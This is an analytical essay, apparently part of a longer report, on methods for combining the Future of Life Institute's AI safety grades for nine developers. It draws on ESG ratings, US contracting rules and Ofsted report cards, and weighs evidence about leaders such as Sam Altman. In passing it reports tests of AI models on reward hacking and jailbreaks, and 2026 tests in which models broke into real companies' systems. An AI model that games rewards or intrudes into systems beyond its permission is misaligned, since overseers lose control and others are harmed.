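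Ignoring the size of the gaps can produce strange results, though. On the July letters, xAI is ahead of Z.ai in Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks, Z.ai is ahead in Current Harms, and they tie in the other three domains. With equal weights, xAI wins by two domains to one. But xAI's leads are only 0.7 and 0.3 points, while Z.ai's is 1.7, so an average puts Z.ai first.

Pairwise comparison can also produce a circular ranking. Suppose developers A, B and C rank in the order A, B, C on research, B, C, A on incidents and C, A, B on disclosure. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three measures, so the rater needs another rule to choose a winner. The OECD also warns that finding the best overall order gets much harder as the number of competitors grows, but a computer can quickly check all 362,880 possible orders for nine developers.

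Finally, a rater can publish separate scores for achievement and misconduct without combining them. This suits readers with different needs, since an engineer choosing an employer may care most about retaliation and a regulator about incidents. The drawback is that many pairs of developers can't be ranked, because one has better research and the other a cleaner record. A journalist who wants a ranking may then combine the scores less carefully than the rater would have.

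### Recombining the July 2026 grades

The table below applies some of these rules to the Future of Life Institute's published letter grades, converted to numbers on the Institute's own scale. An A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F zero; a plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. The last column gives half the weight to Current Harms and a tenth to each of the other domains.

| Developer | Published score | Equal average of letters | Geometric mean | Minimum | Half the weight on Current Harms |
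|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 1.3 | 2.61 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 1.3 | 2.06 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.87 | 1.0 | 1.97 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 | 1.09 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

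The averages in the third column are lower than the published scores because letters round down.

The top three stay in the same order in every column, except that Anthropic and OpenAI tie under the minimum. That tie comes from rounding. Both have a D+ for Existential Safety, but the Institute reports that Anthropic leads that domain, so Anthropic's unrounded minimum must be slightly higher.

The rule matters a lot for the lower-ranked developers. The geometric mean and the minimum give all six remaining developers zero, because each has an F for Existential Safety. The zeros exaggerate how alike the six are, since an F covers any score below 0.7. If an F counts as 0.35, the middle of that range, their geometric means run from 0.99 for Meta to 0.39 for Mistral.

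Giving Current Harms half the weight drops Meta from fourth to sixth, behind Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, and lifts DeepSeek above xAI. Meta's drop doesn't depend on rounding. Given its published total and its D- for Current Harms, its unrounded score under these weights would be between 1.07 and 1.19, while Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai would each have at least 1.20. DeepSeek's lead over xAI is less certain, because its unrounded score would be between 0.56 and 0.68 and xAI's between 0.39 and 0.67. xAI could still be ahead if its F for Current Harms was close to the next grade up.

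### When one developer is ahead on everything

The top three keep their order because each dominates the developers ranked below it, meaning it scores at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. In the July letter grades, Anthropic matches or beats OpenAI in all six domains, OpenAI matches or beats Google DeepMind in all six, and Google DeepMind beats each of the other six developers in every domain.

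Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) proved in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* that a ranking holds under every set of weights exactly when the higher-ranked option is at least as good on every measure. If X is at least as good as Y on every measure, no weighted average can put X behind Y. If X is worse on even one measure, a rater can put all the weight on that measure and reverse the order. The numbers assigned to the letter grades don't matter either, as long as a better grade gets a higher number. A rater who thought an A should be worth ten times as much as a B would still rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third.

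The nine developers form 36 pairs, and in 31 of them one developer dominates the other on the published letter grades. Changing the weights can therefore reorder only five pairs, all below third place. Mistral comes last under any positive weights because the other eight all dominate it.

This holds for the letter grades but not entirely for the scores behind them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a C+ for Risk Assessment, but the Future of Life Institute names OpenAI as the leader in that domain, so OpenAI must have the highest unrounded score. Anthropic therefore doesn't strictly dominate OpenAI, and a rater who gave Risk Assessment enough weight could put OpenAI first. That weight would have to be at least 57 percent if the other domains shared the rest equally, because two scores in the C+ range can differ by at most 0.4 points and Anthropic's overall lead is 0.38.

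Comparing letter grades can even put two developers in the wrong order. Alibaba Cloud has the same letter as Z.ai in five domains and a better one in governance, so it dominates Z.ai on letters. But its published overall score is 0.87, and Z.ai's is 0.88. Z.ai must have scored enough higher than Alibaba Cloud within the letters they share to make up the difference.

Dominance at the top is also specific to this edition and this index. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 grades, OpenAI had a C- for Current Harms and Google DeepMind had a C, so Google DeepMind would have overtaken OpenAI if that domain had carried about half the weight. Rankings based on model tests are even less settled. In the Gray Swan results that iAfrica reported, Google led on prompt injection and OpenAI led on reward hacking, so a rating built from those two tests could put either company first, depending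 on the weights.

### How far the weights have to move

For the five pairs without dominance, a rater can calculate how much the weights must change to reverse the order. The calculations below start from an equally weighted average of the letter grades, with each of the six domains at 16.7 percent, then raise one domain's weight while the other five share the rest equally.

| Order under equal weights | Domain that could reverse it | Weight at which they tie |
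|---|---|---|
| Z.ai above xAI | Risk Assessment | 29% |
| xAI above DeepSeek | Current Harms | 36% |
| Alibaba Cloud above xAI | Risk Assessment | 38% |
| Meta above Alibaba Cloud | Current Harms | 39% |
| Meta above Z.ai | Current Harms | 44% |

None of these weights is outlandish. A person could reasonably think that past harm should count for two-fifths of a safety grade, which would put Alibaba Cloud above Meta.

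Foster and colleagues offer a single number for comparing how secure different rankings are. It depends on the gap between two overall scores, *g*, and on the largest lead, *b*, that the lower-ranked developer has on any one measure:

robustness = g / (g + b)

The answer is 1 if the higher-ranked developer is at least as good on everything, and close to zero if a slight change of weights would reverse the order. For Meta over Alibaba Cloud it is 0.37 / (0.37 + 1.0), or 0.27, and for Z.ai over xAI it is only 0.14. A rater could print this figure beside each pair of neighboring developers in a table, so readers would know which rankings to take seriously.

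Changes over time need the same check. In *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness*, Seth and McGillivray (2016) tested countries' gains on the United Nations' Human Development Index and found that more than two-thirds of the improvements between 1980 and 2013 did not hold under the alternative weights they tried. Meta's improvement in the AI Safety Index also depends on the weights. Its overall score rose by 0.22 between December and July even though its grade for Current Harms fell. If Current Harms had carried half the weight in both editions, Meta's score would have gone from 1.19 to between 1.07 and 1.19, so at best it would have stayed the same.

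Because developers may complain that any fixed weights are unfair to them, one option is to give each developer the weights that suit it best, a method the OECD calls benefit of the doubt. Each developer's score is then its weighted total divided by the best total that any developer achieves with the same weights. With the July letter grades, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could both put all their weight on Risk Assessment, where they tie with Anthropic, and all three would score 1. Meta would choose Safety Frameworks, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would choose Current Harms, and those three would tie at 0.63.

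If each developer could choose its own weights, nobody could blame a low score on the rater's priorities. But a developer with a record of misconduct would give conduct no weight. To prevent this, the rater would have to set a minimum weight for conduct and justify that number.

The OECD's more general advice is to try several defensible rules and report the range of ranks that each competitor gets. Using the published scores, the equal average of letters, the version with half the weight on Current Harms and pairwise comparison, the bottom six come out as follows:

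- Meta: 4th to 6th
- Alibaba Cloud: 4th to 6th
- Z.ai: 5th to 7th
- xAI: 5th to 8th
- DeepSeek: 7th or 8th
- Mistral: 9th

The Index gives good grounds for placing Mistral below Meta but much weaker grounds for ranking Z.ai against Alibaba Cloud.

### What letter grades hide

A rater who uses letter grades must also divide the combined scores into bands. OpenAI lost the plus from its grade in July because its score fell by 0.03 points, while Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, and its grade stayed at C. If DeepMind's score falls another 0.02 points, its grade will drop to C-.

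Bands also hide real differences. Axios correctly reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, but their scores are 0.27 apart, nine times the drop that lowered OpenAI's grade from a C+ to a C.

Rounding distorts the overall grade more when a rater rounds before combining the scores. The Institute averages unrounded domain scores and converts only the final result to a letter. Someone who averages the published domain letters instead will give four of the nine developers a lower overall grade. Google DeepMind falls from a C to a C-, Meta from a D+ to a D, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud from a D- to an F. The Institute could prevent this by publishing the domain scores as numbers, as it did in December.

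### Good and bad conduct inside a single grade

All of these calculations start from domain grades, and the reviewers had already weighed good conduct against bad when they set those grades. In Current Harms, they praised Anthropic's test results and its refusal to support domestic surveillance, criticized its "questionable military engagements", and combined these judgments into a single B-. Applying a minimum or a geometric mean to the six domains would limit how much a high grade in one domain could offset a low grade in another, but not how much good conduct could offset bad within a domain.

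The reviewers said Alibaba Cloud had retaliated against a whistleblower who reported a sexual assault. They had no reports of retaliation at Z.ai. Yet Alibaba Cloud got a D- for governance and Z.ai got an F, presumably because other parts of the domain outweighed the whistleblower case. A gate that required at least a D- for governance would therefore let Alibaba Cloud through and stop Z.ai, even if the rater had introduced it specifically to punish retaliation.

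To avoid this, a rater has to apply the rule before combining the good and bad conduct. For the Index, the Institute would have to ask reviewers for separate grades on the incident record, military use and the treatment of whistleblowers. It could then cap a developer's overall grade for a serious failing on any of the three, and readers could see which failing triggered the cap.

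## What ratings in other fields show about mixing good and bad conduct

Raters of ordinary companies, government contractors and schools have had to weigh good conduct against bad for much longer than raters of AI developers have. In a few cases, researchers have checked their ratings against what happened afterward.

### Strengths and concerns in the KLD ratings

Kinder, Lydenberg, Domini Research & Analytics (KLD) rated the social responsibility of US companies for investors. In areas such as the environment, employee relations and products, it listed "strengths" and "concerns" separately and marked each item as present or absent. In July 2006 KLD dropped Coca-Cola from one of its stock indexes over the company's labor and environmental practices in developing countries, and the largest US retirement fund, TIAA-CREF, then sold more than 50 million Coca-Cola shares.

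Academics who used KLD's data often subtracted the concerns from the strengths to get a single number. A company with five strengths and five concerns then scored zero, the same as a company with none. Mattingly and Berman (2006), in *Measurement Of Corporate Social Action*, used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which items tend to occur together, to group the KLD items. They found four distinct groupings, not the single scale they would expect if companies with many strengths tended to have few concerns. They concluded that positive and negative conduct are different things and that researchers should stop combining them.

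Three years later, Aaron Chatterji, David Levine and Michael Toffel compared KLD's environmental ratings with companies' pollution and their violations of environmental rules. The concerns summarized past performance fairly well, and companies with more concerns polluted slightly more and broke slightly more rules in later years. The strengths did not accurately predict either outcome. Subtracting concerns from strengths therefore combines a weak predictor with one that had no demonstrated predictive value.

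The KLD result is a reason to check whether AI developers with good research records go on to cause fewer harms before using those records to forecast conduct. Safety research may predict conduct better than KLD's strengths did, because a developer can build the results directly into its products. But Google DeepMind has one of the longest publication lists, and one of its models did badly in FAR.AI's jailbreak tests. The KLD result matters less for a rating that assigns credit, since useful research deserves credit whatever the developer does next.

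There is also some evidence that bad ratings change behavior. In another study, which covered nearly 600 US firms, Chatterji and Toffel found that firms with poor initial ratings from KLD later improved their environmental performance more than other firms did, according to Duurzaam Ondernemen, a Dutch site that covers sustainable business. Firms with poor records also have the most room to improve, so the ratings may not explain all of the difference.

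### LSEG's adjustment for controversies

The London Stock Exchange Group, or LSEG, sells environmental, social and governance (ESG) data on more than 17,000 companies, a business formerly called Refinitiv. One of its products starts with a score for a company's ESG practices, based on what the company reports, and adjusts it for scandals in the news. Both the ESG score *E* and the controversies score *C* run from 0 to 100, and a company with no controversies gets 100 for the second. The methodology that LSEG (2026) put into effect on July 1 gives this rule:

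combined score = (E + C) / 2 if C is lower than E; otherwise E

The table applies it to three companies with equally bad controversies scores.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESG score | 80 | 30 | 15 |
| Controversies score | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Combined score | 50 | 25 | 15 |
| Points lost | 30 | 5 | 0 |

The deduction is half the gap between the two scores, so the same record lowers A's score by six times as much as B's and leaves C's unchanged. This makes some sense as a forecast, because A's high score came from its policies and reports, and the scandals suggest that those don't work, while B's score was already low. It is much harder to defend as a way of assigning blame, because the companies with the worst practices lose the fewest points for the same misconduct. A rating of AI developers that used this rule would penalize Anthropic more than Mistral for an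 identical incident.

The effect is uneven in LSEG's illustration, which covers 22 water utilities. A company with a controversies score of 25 falls from fourth place to tenth. Another, with a controversies score of 75, loses nothing because its ESG score is only 42.

LSEG also bases the controversies score on how a company ranks within its industry, which works poorly when the industry is small or when every company in it behaves badly. If all nine developers in the AI Safety Index had controversies and no two had equal records, LSEG's formula would give the least bad of them a 94, however bad its record was.

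LSEG gives a controversy at a large company a third of the weight of one at a small company, because large companies get more press attention. This is a crude version of the exposure adjustment, and it discounts deliberate wrongdoing as much as accidents. It would also treat OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic alike, since all four are far above the $10 billion threshold for a large company.

In March 2026 LSEG introduced a second family of scores, which run from 0 to 5. LSEG's *ESG Scores and ESG Scores Plus scoring methodology* (2026) describes a core score for a company's practices and "Plus" versions that add other information. One Plus version multiplies the controversies score, on which 5 is now the worst result, by 0.476 and subtracts it from the core score, so the largest possible deduction is about 2.4 points. LSEG deliberately shrinks any net deduction for companies whose core score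 is already below the median. It treats the score as information for investors, and it thinks bad news adds less information about a company that already scores badly.

LSEG makes similar choices when it counts incidents. Each incident loses weight steadily over two years and then drops out of the score. On that schedule, the sexualized images that Grok made in January 2026 would already count for little more than half as much as they did at first, and they would drop out of xAI's score in early 2028. LSEG then averages ten categories of misconduct equally, so clean records in nine categories can largely offset a bad record in the tenth, even though the score covers only misconduct. Before the adjustment for size, a company with the worst possible record on child labor and a clean record elsewhere would get only 0.5 on a scale where 5 is the worst.

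According to the trade publication A-Team Insight, LSEG designed the new scores so that clients could choose the components they need. This is a clear advantage over the old combined score, because an investor who cares about scandals can look at that component alone.

### Why ratings of the same company disagree

ESG raters often disagree about the same company. MIT Sloan, summarizing an early draft of *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022), reported an average correlation of 0.61 between the scores of five leading raters, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. *Aggregate Confusion* covered six raters in its final version and divided their disagreement into three parts: scope (which subjects a rater includes), measurement (how it assesses each one) and weight (how much each counts).

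A made-up example shows how such a division works. Rater A gives a developer 80 for research and 40 for incidents and weights them equally, for an overall score of 60. Rater B also gives it 80 for research, but gives it 20 for incidents and adds a score of 20 for lobbying. B weights research at 30 percent, incidents at 45 percent and lobbying at 25 percent, so its overall score is 38. Changing B's method into A's one step at a time accounts for the whole 22-point gap.

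| Change to Rater B's method | B's score | Part of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | |
| Drop lobbying, which A does not cover | 44 | Scope: 6 points |
| Use A's mark for incidents | 56 | Measurement: 12 points |
| Use A's weights | 60 | Weight: 4 points |

Berg and colleagues attributed 56 percent of the disagreement across the real ratings to measurement, 38 percent to scope and only 6 percent to weight. The exact split depends somewhat on the order of the steps.

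Differences in weights explain only a small share of the disagreement among ESG ratings, even though people who argue about a rating tend to focus on its weights, perhaps because they are easy to see. The AI ratings show signs of the same pattern, since xAI's sharply different transparency results in December 2025 came mainly from differences in scope. But this doesn't prove that anyone's weights are right. If every rater gives misconduct too little weight, they will agree with one another on weights and all be wrong.

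Berg and colleagues also detected a rater effect, in which a rater's overall opinion of a company influences the marks it gets on particular subjects. This could matter for the AI Safety Index, whose reviewers know which company they are grading. In most pairs of developers, one matches or beats the other on every published letter grade. Some developers may be better at everything, but reviewers who let a good general impression affect every grade would produce the same result. Having one group grade research and another grade misconduct would reduce this risk.

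Forcing every rater to use the same method would produce more agreement, but not necessarily better ratings. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that ESG scores contain useful information even though raters disagree, and that a standard method would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate. EU law instead requires ESG raters to explain their methods. For example, LSEG has to disclose whether a rating covers one factor or combines several.

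### Integrity as a condition of US government contracts

US federal agencies judge a company's integrity separately from the technical merit of its proposal. The law allows them to award contracts only to "responsible" suppliers, and one of the conditions is a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics. An excellent design can't make up for failing that condition. The separation isn't complete, because agencies can also score how well a company performed on earlier contracts.

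An agency can go further and exclude a company from new contracts across the government. Officials can suspend a company temporarily on "adequate evidence" while an investigation continues, but debarment, which generally lasts no more than three years, requires a conviction, a civil judgment or proof that misconduct is more likely than not. The rules say exclusion is meant to protect the government, not to punish, so officials can consider whether the company has since replaced the people responsible or improved its controls. An AI rating could adopt most of these rules. A lawsuit might lead to a provisional warning, and a court finding against the company might lead to a failed gate, with a set date for the rater to review the decision.

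Gates are hard to enforce when a government has few suppliers. In July 2003 the US Air Force suspended three Boeing units from new contracts because Boeing had obtained thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's documents during a competition to launch military satellites. The two companies were the government's main suppliers of large rockets, so excluding one made the government more dependent on the other. The suspension ended in March 2005. Officials who want the best AI models also have few suppliers to choose from, and may be tempted to find all of them responsible. An independent rater is under less pressure because it can fail all nine developers without losing access to anything it needs.

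### From one grade to report cards in English schools

England's school inspectorate, Ofsted, used to give each school one of four overall grades, from "outstanding" to "inadequate". A single serious failing could decide the grade. Inspectors lowered Caversham Primary School from the top grade to the bottom because of failings in how it protected children, although they judged it good in other areas. The headteacher, Ruth Perry, took her own life in 2023, and an inquest found that the inspection had contributed to her death.

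Overall grades hid the most about the lowest-rated schools. FFT Education Datalab, a research group, analyzed 3,660 school inspections from 2023–24, Schools Week reported. Nearly all "outstanding" schools had the same grade in all four areas that inspectors judged, but only 25 percent of "inadequate" schools did. The other three-quarters had a higher grade in at least one area.

In September 2024 the government abolished the overall grade for state schools. The Department for Education (2024) cited research in which only 29 percent of teachers and fewer than 40 percent of parents supported one-word judgments. Since November 2025, Ofsted has issued report cards that grade areas such as achievement and inclusion separately on a five-point scale, from "urgent improvement" to "exceptional", with no overall judgment. It marks safeguarding only as "met" or "not met".

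Ofsted has dropped its single label, but some failings still have consequences that good grades elsewhere can't prevent. *Ofsted monitoring processes and categories of concern*, a guide from the NEU, the largest teachers' union, explains that a school is put in an official category of concern if it fails safeguarding or gets "urgent improvement" in an area such as achievement. AI raters could similarly publish separate grades for research, testing and conduct, and a pass or fail on a few basic requirements.

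Report cards have not ended the complaints. LBC's *Head teachers demand Government halts graded Ofsted inspections* describes a survey of more than 5,000 people by NAHT, a union for school leaders. Nearly three-quarters of the leaders thought inspections had been getting worse over the past year. NAHT wants ministers to replace grades with short written reports. Independent research that Ofsted published in October is more favorable. In it, 81 percent of providers thought their report card was accurate, and 48 percent thought the benefits of inspection outweighed the negatives, while 31 percent disagreed. But nearly half of those in schools reported harm to their own or their staff's mental wellbeing. The two surveys asked different people different questions, and Ofsted's also covered nurseries and colleges. Both suggest that splitting a grade into parts relieves little of the pressure when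 the parts still carry serious consequences.

The pressure on a headteacher has no close equivalent at a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but two other criticisms apply directly to AI ratings. First, the grades may partly measure a school's circumstances. Chantler-Hicks (2026), in *What can we learn from the first year of Ofsted report cards?*, reports that schools with more disadvantaged pupils were more likely to be marked down for achievement and for attendance and behavior. Ofsted denies that it bluntly compares schools with national averages and says it takes pupils' starting points into account. The education secretary, Lucy Powell, wants inspections to recognize context differently but has not announced details. Raters of AI developers face the same difficulty because developers differ in their exposure.

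The second criticism is that Ofsted still combines unlike things within individual grades. It gives one grade for attendance and behavior, and headteachers complained that poor attendance could hide their good work on behavior. Tes' *Ofsted confirms no major framework changes despite criticism* (2026) reports that Ofsted refused to separate the two but promised to add subheadings. The AI Safety Index has the same problem with its single letter grade for Current Harms, and subheadings alone would not solve it.

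Changing how grades are combined may also change the grades themselves. Chantler-Hicks reports in *More schools get positive Ofsted scores after headline grades ditched* that in the first year without an overall grade, inspectors graded the same areas on the same scale, but more schools were rated good or outstanding in most areas. Schools may have improved, inspectors may have visited a different mix of schools, or inspectors may previously have chosen area grades to fit the overall grade they had in mind. Anyone rating AI developers who introduces a cap should watch for the last possibility, because a reviewer who knows that a D+ will cap a developer's final grade may give a C- instead.

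### Where the comparison with AI developers fails

The evidence from other fields comes from large samples, while the AI Safety Index covers only nine developers. LSEG covers thousands of companies, and the 921 schools in Ofsted's *The ‘achievement’ grade, attainment data and schools in challenging circumstances* (2026) were only 4 percent of England's state-funded schools. With nine companies, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual test, while with 600 companies 0.08 is enough. KLD's concerns were only weakly linked to later pollution, so an equally weak link among AI developers would be undetectable.

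Developers' records are also short. LSEG's scores go back to 2002, whereas ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, and several of the nine developers were founded after that. Their products change so quickly that an incident from two years ago may involve a model that nobody uses anymore. Such an incident can still be good evidence about the people in charge if they haven't left.

Outcomes are harder to observe for AI developers, too. Researchers could test KLD's environmental ratings because US law requires many industrial plants to report their toxic emissions, and regulators record violations. California's incident reports under SB 53 could eventually serve a similar purpose for AI, but the state keeps individual reports confidential. There is also no obvious single outcome to predict, and people who agree on every fact about an AI developer could still disagree about whether it had been safe.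 *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, 2025) notes that ESG ratings have no single measurable result to check against either, unlike credit ratings, which can be compared with whether borrowers repaid.

The greatest difficulty is that the harms many AI raters fear most have not happened. No developer has lost control of a model in a way that caused a catastrophe, so incident records can't show which developer is most likely to. Raters have to rely on research, safety frameworks and plans, which resemble KLD's strengths more than its concerns, and only the concerns were predictive. Near misses, such as the 2026 tests in which models broke into real companies' systems, may be better evidence because they involve actual behavior, but nobody yet knows how well they predict more serious harm.

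## Judging a leader, and whether good work offsets wrongdoing

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. In the announcement by OpenAI (2023), the directors said they were grateful for his "many contributions to the founding and growth of OpenAI", but that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for them to do their job. They kept the two judgments separate. His part in building the company did not help them decide whether they could oversee him.

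Altman was back within five days, after employees and investors campaigned for his return. A committee of the new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down. It also found that the directors had the authority to fire him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board expressed full confidence in him.

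The summary leaves open whether Altman had misled anyone. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had accurately described its reasons, which is different from concluding that the reasons were true. Outsiders can't look further because no written report was published. According to Techzine, six people involved in the inquiry said the inquiry appeared designed to limit transparency.

### Why a leader is harder to rate than a company

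A company deserves credit for its safety research, but it is hard to say how much of that credit should go to its chief executive. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz investigated OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for The New Yorker in 2026. Marantz said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that Altman's main contribution was bringing technical talent and investors together. A rater could credit Altman with hiring and funding the researchers who wrote OpenAI's safety papers, but would also have to consider Jan Leike's complaint. Leike led alignment research at OpenAI and wrote on leaving in 2024 that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

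Blame is also shared, so one workable rule is to hold leaders responsible for what they decided, and for what they knew about and could have stopped. If the claim that Mark Zuckerberg approved romantic chatbots for minors is true, it counts fully against him. OpenAI's decision not to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker counts against Altman only if it reached him or followed from a policy he had set. This rule gives leaders a reason not to find things out, but a rater can reduce that problem by treating a failure to arrange proper oversight as a decision in its own right.

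Much of the evidence about leaders comes from their colleagues. Farrow and Marantz spoke to more than 100 people close to Altman and found a long list of smaller episodes, but no single piece of proof that explained his firing. In one episode, Altman apparently told colleagues that he was a champion ping-pong player and turned out to be one of the worst in the office. (Altman says it was probably a joke.) Other people alleged that he had deceived executives and board members about the safety testing a product required. Farrow said most of their sources felt they couldn't rely on what Altman told them. But Farrow also thought him less Machiavellian than his harshest critics do, and reported that Altman admits he was a people pleaser and says he has changed.

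Many of Altman's best-known critics have a competing interest. Dario Amodei, former technology chief Mira Murati and former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever all left OpenAI and founded other AI companies, and Leike joined Anthropic. They may gain if customers and recruits distrust Altman. However, people who stop trusting their boss tend to leave, and AI experts who leave tend to join or start another AI company, so their later jobs are poor evidence that they made the complaints up. The complaints are also somewhat more credible because Helen Toner, a former director who did not leave to run a competitor, made similar ones.

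A rater also has to decide which conduct matters for safety. A useful test is whether the same behavior, if repeated, could let a danger go unnoticed or uncorrected. Misleading a board would meet that test, unlike boasting about ping-pong, because directors who can't trust a chief executive on other subjects have little reason to trust him on safety. That reasoning applies even though WilmerHale found that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports that jurors heard Elon Musk had a hot temper, which would matter for safety if it made his engineers afraid to bring him bad news.

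### What the Musk trial decided

The allegations about Altman's honesty became firmer in spring 2026, when former colleagues repeated them under oath in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman, and Microsoft. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports Murati's complaint that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite". CBS News reported that Toner described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed writing a 2023 memo to the board that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

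Sutskever later signed a letter supporting Altman's return and testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. His account shows that at least one signer had a reason other than trust in Altman, though people often cite the support of more than 700 employees that week as a sign that they trusted him.

Altman denied the charge. He told the court there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman first called himself honest and trustworthy. Pressed to answer, he said, "I do not think so" (DW).

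Musk accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity, to which he had given $38 million, into a business that enriched insiders. He asked the court to remove both men from their posts and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. On May 18, after three weeks of evidence, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case.

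The jurors in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk sued in August 2024, and the time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He said he did not know about the breach until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps on OpenAI's profits. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit company dated from 2019. The jury agreed with OpenAI that he had sued too late.

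The verdict is a finding of fact, and it counts against Musk's account of what he knew and when. The jury did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity or whether Altman had deceived his colleagues. Gonzalez Rogers said during the trial that the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe" (Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026)), but the jurors did not have to say whether they believed Altman about his candor.

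Both sides then overstated the result. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said the jury had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts". Musk wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity, according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*, although no court had found that they stole it. He promised to appeal. A rater should record the sworn testimony together with Altman's denial, but should not treat the verdict as clearing him or as evidence against him.

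### Dossiers on leaders

The Midas Project and The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files* (2025) is one of the two main dossiers on AI leaders. It has a section on Altman's integrity and others on OpenAI's restructuring, its safety practices and its directors' conflicts of interest. Its evidence includes legal complaints, open letters, social media posts and press reports. Nolan (2025) noted in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that news outlets had already published much of this material, so a rater should not count that part as new evidence.

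In The Verge's *The 'OpenAI Files' will help you understand how Sam Altman's company works* (2025), Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, which compiled the files with The Tech Oversight Project, called them an archival project that leaves readers to draw their own conclusions. But The Tech Oversight Project's director stated as fact in its press release that Altman had repeatedly lied to board members. The documents support only the weaker claim that several people who worked closely with him accused him of lying. The groups say they had no funding or help from Musk or any OpenAI competitor. OpenAI declined to comment to The Verge and did not respond to Fortune.

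*Artificial Guarantees*, which ControlAI dates to January 2025, relies on leaders' public words and actions, so readers can check it more easily, but it is hard to decide what counts as a contradiction. For example, ControlAI contrasts Altman's warning that AI could mean "lights out for all of us" with his later prediction that very advanced AI would change the world less than people think. The later statement may be a convenient change of tone or an honest change of mind, but neither breaks a promise. Another entry pairs the same warning with a different later remark, so a reader who counts entries would count the warning twice.

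The dossier accuses Amodei of calling for AI testing and auditing while lobbying against a version of them in California. This fairly describes one stage in the debate over SB 1047, when Anthropic asked for substantial changes to the bill in July 2024. After legislators amended it, Amodei wrote to the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the entry omits this letter. Someone who read only the entry would think Amodei had simply opposed the bill, though critics can still argue that the changes Anthropic won made it too weak.

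ControlAI went further in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, arguing that AI companies have a pattern of deliberately shifting their statements as a form of lobbying. Comparing earlier and later quotations can show that someone's position changed, but not that they changed it as a tactic.

The other leaders have drawn serious criticism too, but the evidence takes different forms:

| Leader | Documented criticism | What the evidence supports |
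|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Co-wrote Google's February 2025 blog post on its new AI principles, which dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons | He publicly defended the change, arguing that democracies should lead in AI; it does not show that he made the decision |
| Elon Musk | Lost a trial in which Twitter investors accused him of fraud | A court result against him, which he has asked an appeals court to review; it concerns a share purchase |
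| Mark Zuckerberg | Allegedly approved romantic chatbots for minors despite staff warnings | An allegation in court filings, which Meta says rest on selected documents |

Law360's *Musk Wants 9th Circ. To Weigh Twitter Investor Trial Loss* describes Musk's appeal. Of the three cases, his ranks highest on the evidence ladder but has the least to do with AI safety. It could still matter to someone deciding whether to trust Musk's public statements about xAI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's testimony in the OpenAI trial that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and to have that control pass to his children after his death. Altman had an obvious interest in saying this, as Musk did in calling Altman a thief.

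Far more public testimony exists about Altman than about Hassabis, partly because Altman's board fired him and a cofounder sued him, so former colleagues had to answer questions under oath. A rater who compares the two men's records is therefore partly comparing how much people have investigated each of them.

### What opinion polls measure

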